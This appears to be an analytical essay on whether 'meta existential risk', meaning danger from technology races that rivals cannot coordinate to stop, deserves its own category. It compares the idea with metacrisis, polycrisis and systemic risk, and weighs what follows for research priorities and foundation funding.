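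The eradication of smallpox depended on both kinds of remedy. The vaccine worked only against smallpox and closely related diseases, and no general improvement in health care would have replaced it. But health workers also needed ways to find outbreaks, and the United States and the Soviet Union had to cooperate during the Cold War. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and some of the campaign's methods and institutions were also useful against other diseases.

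Bostrom also begins his practical advice with specific measures, although he thinks only general ones could protect against every type of black ball. He suggests tracking dangerous biological materials, checking the backgrounds of workers in certain laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone else. These measures might fail against a technology that needed no special equipment, but they could start now. A government that learned to inspect biology laboratories without stealing their secrets would also have a better chance of persuading its rivals to accept inspections of the next technology.

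## Should it count as a separate category of existential risk?

A category of risk can name a distinct way for humanity to lose its future, group risks with the same cause, or help people decide what to study and fund. Greaves compares definitions of existential catastrophe by how useful they might be, and expects that arguments for preferring one will often be inconclusive. The category of meta existential risk can be assessed in the same way, and may serve only some of these purposes.

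Medicine has categories of all three kinds. Lung cancer is a cause of death. Smoking is a risk factor, which doctors treat as a category because it causes lung cancer, heart disease and strokes, and because they can measure how much people smoke before anyone falls ill. Governments group rare diseases together, though they have little in common biologically, because drug companies would otherwise neglect most of them.

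### Metacrisis, polycrisis and other related ideas

Several existing concepts cover some of the same ground:

| Concept | What it names | Requires new technology? | Requires coordination failure? | Reaches existential scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta existential risk | Danger from fast-growing technologies that people cannot jointly stop or steer | Yes | Yes | Yes, by definition |
| Metacrisis | Shared causes of today's global crises | No | In Schmachtenberger's version | It could |
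| Polycrisis | Crises in several global systems that make one another worse | No | No | Rarely, if ever |
| Systemic risk | The chance that a failure spreads and breaks a whole system | No | No | Rarely, if ever |
| Risk factor | Anything that raises existential risk without being an existential catastrophe | No | No | Only through other risks |
| Vulnerable world hypothesis | The claim that continued invention makes devastation extremely likely by default | Yes | For most types of vulnerability | In one version |

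The term "metacrisis" has the most varied meanings. *Metacrisis*, an overview of the idea's history, traces it to a 1970 document by the Club of Rome, which argued that the world's problems formed a single "meta-problem" that nobody could solve by dividing it up. Recent writers disagree about the underlying cause. Some emphasise outer causes, such as economic incentives, and others inner ones, such as culture and psychology. The philosopher of education Zak Stein thinks the most pressing problems are in people's minds, and a book he co-wrote blames a "global intimacy disorder". The theologian John Milbank and the political theorist Adrian Pabst blame liberal individualism. Nate Hagens, a former financier, blames an economy that depends on a temporary supply of fossil fuels.

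Schmachtenberger is on the outer side. He accepts that culture matters, but argues that an AI company with a wise and careful culture would probably lose its market to a faster competitor. Meta existential risk is close to his version of the metacrisis, but covers only technology.

Writers who believe there is a root cause name such different ones that they have not yet shown it exists. One reply is that inner and outer causes both contribute, but *Metacrisis* points out that a metacrisis with many interacting causes is hard to tell apart from a polycrisis.

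The French thinkers Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern introduced the word "polycrisis" in the 1990s. *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a recent definition, in which crises in several global systems "become causally entangled in ways that significantly degrade humanity's prospects". An earlier version required at least three systems and catastrophic, irreversible harm. The lower threshold made it easier to argue that the world was already in a polycrisis after Covid, the invasion of Ukraine and the inflation that followed, but it also means that a polycrisis can fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

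Some people use "polycrisis" and "metacrisis" as synonyms, but polycrisis researchers generally deny that a polycrisis has a single underlying cause. Some Marxist critics object to the term "polycrisis" because they think that capitalism is the underlying cause and that talk of complexity hides this.

The topic page groups polycrisis with Manheim's fragile world hypothesis. It also gives a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which collapse is not inevitable but may deserve as much concern as extinction. This is because survivors might find it very hard to rebuild modern technology, each later recovery might be harder than the last, or a rebuilt society might have worse values. If any of these is true, a polycrisis could reach existential scale by causing a collapse.

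The 2008 financial crisis made systemic risk the most familiar of these ideas. In *Are we headed toward a "polycrisis"?*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner (2023) describes how the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers spread to a money market fund that investors considered very safe. The fund had lent money to Lehman, and when the fund's shares fell below a dollar, credit markets seized up. Few people had seen the connection beforehand. The crisis did not require a dangerous new technology, and the world recovered from it.

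### A distinct way to perish

Bostrom's 2013 paper divides existential catastrophes into four kinds. Humanity could die out early. It could collapse or stagnate and so never reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest achievable level of productivity and control over nature. It could reach maturity in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach it and then be ruined. An engineered virus that killed everyone would belong to the first kind, a nuclear war from which humanity never recovered to the second, and a permanent high-tech tyranny to the third. Every catastrophe that a technology race might cause fits one of these four kinds, so meta existential risk does not add a fifth.

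Proponents can reply that great-power war isn't a separate way to perish either, yet Ord thinks it matters more than most of the hazards on his list. This is a good reply, but it implies that meta existential risk is a risk factor, so adding it to a list of hazards would count the same danger twice.

*Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2021), challenges the distinction between risks and risk factors. They argue that nobody understands human society well enough to sort catastrophes this way. Researchers call AI a direct risk because they can describe how it might kill everyone, but much of that account is speculative. The usual definitions also leave open how much of humanity's potential must be lost and how likely it must be that the loss is permanent, so two researchers could agree on all the facts about a disaster and still disagree about whether it was existential.

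Cremer and Kemp think we should ask how much a process or event raises the overall chance of extinction, given the state of the world at the time, rather than whether it is an existential risk. On this approach, AI and coordination failure both contribute to the risk, and neither is secondary. This is the best answer to the objection that meta existential risk is only a risk factor. But the same reasoning would apply equally to weak infrastructure or extreme inequality, so it gives no particular reason to put coordination failure in its own category.

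Some of their other criticisms also apply to the definition of meta existential risk. They point out that humanity must decide what its potential is before anyone can say what threatens it, whereas Ord would make the world safe first and have that discussion later. That definition refers to technology that conflicts with "human values", a term as unclear as humanity's potential. Someone who hopes to overcome human biology might see a slowdown in biotechnology as a threat, while others might welcome it.

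Cremer and Kemp also object to the assumption that nobody can stop technological progress, and the definition makes the strongest form of that assumption. One of their counterexamples is weather modification. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 convention banned hostile uses of such techniques. Research seems to have declined afterwards. This is only modest evidence of restraint, since it was never clear how useful weather modification would be as a weapon.

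The name could also cause confusion. Ord estimated existential risk at 1 in 6, but according to Cremer and Kemp, journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction. "Meta existential risk" sounds like an additional, larger danger, but it refers to a cause of dangers that people have already counted, so the category does more harm than good when used to name a way humanity could perish.

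### A common cause

The case for grouping risks by cause is better. When hazards have a strong common cause, weakening that cause can do more good than removing one of the hazards. Cremer and Kemp complain that the main texts on existential risk rarely examine why people create the dangers, and a category based on causes would encourage researchers to do so.

Such a category can also include technologies that nobody has invented yet. Ord's list has no row for mirror life, but a theory about rivals and dangerous inventions could apply to it as soon as it becomes possible. However, Ord's list does have a row for unforeseen man-made risks. A theory of coordination can help predict whether laboratories will hold back from an invention, but it can't identify which inventions are dangerous. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria discovered the danger by working out how immune systems would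 respond to them.

One objection is that the risks have too little in common to form one category. Billions of people contribute to climate change, about a dozen companies build the most advanced AI, and a single person might release an engineered virus. Natural pandemics need not involve new technology. But smoking also causes diseases in different ways, by damaging DNA in the lungs and by damaging arteries. Smoking is still a useful category of risk because quitting reduces the risk of all these diseases.

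However, "better coordination" is a much less specific remedy than giving up cigarettes. An agreement between two governments to inspect each other's data centres is quite different from an agreement among 200 governments to tax carbon, and progress on one may bring no progress on the other. Separate categories for technology races and overused commons would be more useful, because the risks within each category are more likely to respond to the same remedy.

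Bostrom already describes those groups as his types 2a and 2b. Proponents could answer that the vulnerable world hypothesis is the much stronger claim that devastation is extremely likely by default. Someone who thinks races add 0.1% to the yearly risk of catastrophe can reject his hypothesis and still want to study races. The distinction is fair, but that person could call races a risk factor, which more people would understand.

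A more serious objection is that coordination failure can explain any outcome equally well, so no outcome supports it. If rivals build a dangerous technology, the explanation is that they failed to coordinate. If they don't build it, a proponent can say that the technology wasn't tempting enough or that the failure is still to come.

To avoid this, proponents would have to say in advance how often they expect restraint. Suppose they predict that rivals will hold back from a tempting and dangerous technology 20% of the time, while sceptics predict 60%. Researchers then choose ten such technologies without knowing what happened to them, and find that rivals held back from six. If the cases are independent, the probability of exactly six is about 0.6% under the proponents' prediction and 25% under the sceptics'. This result would favour the sceptics by about 46 to 1. Two cases of restraint out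 of ten would favour the proponents by about 28 to 1.

Nobody has carried out such a test, and it would be hard to agree on which technologies were tempting. But the calculation shows that fairly few cases could count strongly for or against the idea, as long as its proponents commit to a number. The absolute claim that people cannot stop dangerous technologies is easier to test, and the history of restraint has already refuted it.

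Grouping risks by cause is therefore worthwhile if researchers can recognise the cause before a catastrophe happens, as they can with "rivals racing to deploy a dangerous technology". Even then, the category may obscure who is responsible, because Kemp's "agents of doom" are particular organisations rather than humanity as a whole.

### Is it just a buzzword?

"Polycrisis" became popular at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2023, and critics quickly attacked it. Drezner reports that the historian Niall Ferguson dismissed it as "just history happening". *Have you heard about "the polycrisis," yet?* describes an initial suspicion that the term was a fancy way of saying "lotta stuff going on!", but concedes that this may have been too harsh.

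Drezner has some sympathy for the idea but thinks the word "distracts more than it adds". He notes that the early 1920s also followed a terrible war and a pandemic, and that inflation was high and democracies turned inward then too. The comparison suggests that the present is less unusual than it seems, but he adds that the world became much darker a decade later. Proponents reply that the world is now far more connected. Air freight, for example, grew sixfold between 1980 and 2020.

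Drezner's main objection is that one crisis can also relieve another. China's Covid lockdowns reduced its demand for goods, which helped limit inflation elsewhere. When Russia cut off energy exports to Europe in 2022, an unusually mild autumn and winter, probably due in part to climate change, reduced the need for heating. He argues that if global systems are as unpredictable as proponents say, it is premature to assume that their crises will make each other worse.

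He is right about the average, but interactions can make extreme outcomes more likely. Suppose two crises would each do 10 units of harm, and their interaction is equally likely to add 8 units or remove 8. The average total is still 20, but half the time the total is 28. If society collapses at 25, the interaction raises the chance of collapse from zero to 50%. People who worry about existential risk therefore have good reason to study interactions, even if as many are helpful as harmful.

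Some of this criticism doesn't apply to meta existential risk, because the concept includes a definite claim about causes. But Drezner also compares fears of a polycrisis to Thomas Malthus's mistaken prediction that population growth would outrun the food supply. Malthus underestimated how quickly farmers would increase production. Someone who extrapolates the growth of a dangerous technology but assumes that safety measures will barely improve may be making a similar mistake.

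The comparison with food has limits, because hungry people pay farmers to grow more, while the market rewards safety much less.

Drezner also worries that talk of a polycrisis encourages fatalism, because a chart with dozens of crises and arrows makes prevention look hopeless. The phrase "unable to stop" could have the same effect, because a government that believed the phrase would have little reason to negotiate.

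### What to study and fund

In January 2023, someone asked on the Effective Altruism Forum why its members paid so little attention to Schmachtenberger's work on the metacrisis. Commenters partly discussed whether the idea was true, but mostly whether it would change what anyone did.

Schmachtenberger made one of the best arguments for a separate category, that preventing each catastrophe through surveillance and control could lead to tyranny. This is a good argument against relying on control for everything, but many specific remedies don't concentrate power. For example, cleaner indoor air makes engineered pandemics less dangerous without giving anyone more authority.

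Another supporter proposed working on trust, which they considered almost totally neglected even though a lack of it holds back progress on nuclear proliferation, climate change and AI safety. A sceptic wanted a clear problem and solution, good evidence, a simple mechanism and some way to tell whether the solution was working. Approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, met that standard. The supporter replied that problems are seldom that simple, and that people who insist on simple solutions may end up making trivial changes while a disaster unfolds.

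The two positions are closer than they seem. Researchers have measured trust in surveys for decades, so a project to increase it could set a target and check whether it was met. Other proposals would be harder to judge. One supporter campaigning for more truthful media admitted having no idea how to measure success.

The sceptics' best point was that dangers can interact strongly without having a root cause that humanity could remove. A writer who had studied Game B, a movement close to Schmachtenberger's ideas, was 75% confident that civilisations like ours are not inherently self-terminating, and 85% confident that many resources already go towards solving collective action problems. If the second judgement is right, an extra million dollars for "coordination" in general may achieve little, because governments, courts and diplomats already spend vastly more on it. The money might still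 do a lot of good in a neglected area, such as methods for verifying limits on AI training.

A more sympathetic commenter thought people underrated coordination problems but was pessimistic about solving them, because reforming broken institutions requires working ones. The commenter suggested expanding the institutions that still function, and would probably have made such work the top priority if powerful AI had seemed further away.

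Another participant knew of no thorough investigation of how a response to the metacrisis should differ from a response to each existential risk. Such an investigation would be a good place to start. Lawrence, Shipman and colleagues, in *global systemic risk*, describe what researchers can miss when they study each danger separately, including slow stresses that make society less able to withstand a catastrophe and small shocks that spread. These are good reasons to study dangers together, but they support research on systemic risk more than they support a category of meta existential risk. Two technologies can interact without a common cause, and the definition of meta existential risk doesn't mention interactions.

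Labels seem to influence what researchers study. Cremer and Kemp found that by May 2021 Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers had 1,046 citations combined, while a 2018 paper that proposed studying vulnerability and exposure as well as hazards had 24. The gap is large, though the newer paper had had much less time to attract citations. A small research programme on technology races, with its own meetings and journals, could bring together specialists on AI, biology and war who seldom read one another's work.

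Giving the category its own share of a foundation's budget is harder to justify. Suppose a foundation divides its money equally between AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change. Adding meta existential risk as a fifth category would cut each existing category's share from 25% to 20%, whether or not anyone had a good proposal for the new one. Comparing individual projects would be better.

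That comparison should include benefits across several hazards, which separate programmes tend to overlook. Suppose a new method of inspection would cost $10 million and be worth $6 million to each of a foundation's programmes on AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. No single programme would pay for it, although together they would gain $18 million. A joint fund would solve this small coordination failure within the foundation, and the programme managers could set one up without agreeing on whether civilisation has a metacrisis.
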